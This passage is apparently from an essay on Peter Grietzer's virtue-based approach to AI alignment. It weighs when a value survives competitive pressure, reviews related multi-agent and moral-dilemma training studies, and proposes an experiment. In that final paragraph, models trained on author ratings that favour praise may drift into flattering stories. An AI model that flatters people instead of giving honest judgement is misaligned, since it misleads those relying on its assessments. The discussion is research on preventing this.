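Grietzer gives two conditions for a value to survive. First, acting well must usually earn the resources needed to go on acting well. A young actor in a regional theatre gains skill and a reputation among directors by acting, and doesn't need to become President of the United States first to attract their interest. Second, it must be possible to become more capable without compromising the value, as an engineering manager can become more effective while staying nice. His argument is strong where these conditions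 hold, but that varies between trades and has to be checked in each one. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable example, because other mathematicians can check a proof and much of the reward for a good one is their respect.

A commenter on *aligning to virtues* argues that an AI committed to fairness would be at a disadvantage against a rival willing to do anything to win. Grietzer claims that acting excellently is the best way to promote excellence, but this compares only acts within the practice, so it doesn't imply that an excellent practitioner would beat someone who ignores the practice.

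### Nobody has run the experiment

In 2023 Grietzer said he was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement of good actions would produce an agent with his two-part utility. He has since reported on the project's funding page, *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, that experimental work with Joel Lehman is in progress. No results seem to be public yet.

The closest experiments don't test whether commitment to a craft keeps an agent consistent under pressure. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave simple learning agents rewards based on moral theories, including virtue ethics, and studied how they chose when self-interest conflicted with the common good. Because the virtue-based reward stayed the same throughout, the study can't show what happens when the reward changes. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a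 small model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas drawn from literature, and its subtitle describes the result as "decisive but pliable". If that finding holds up, practice at making judgements can make a model more decisive without making it harder to sway.

Researchers could run a direct test by training three copies of a model to edit stories. They would reward the first for the quality of each edit, plus a small, capped bonus for the quality of its later edits. They would reward the second for total quality over the long run, with no cap, and teach the third a list of rules. They would then train all three on ratings from authors, who slightly prefer praise to correction, and periodically have editors who had no part in the training judge the edits blind. If Grietzer is right, the first copy should keep cutting slack paragraphs after the other two have started to praise them.
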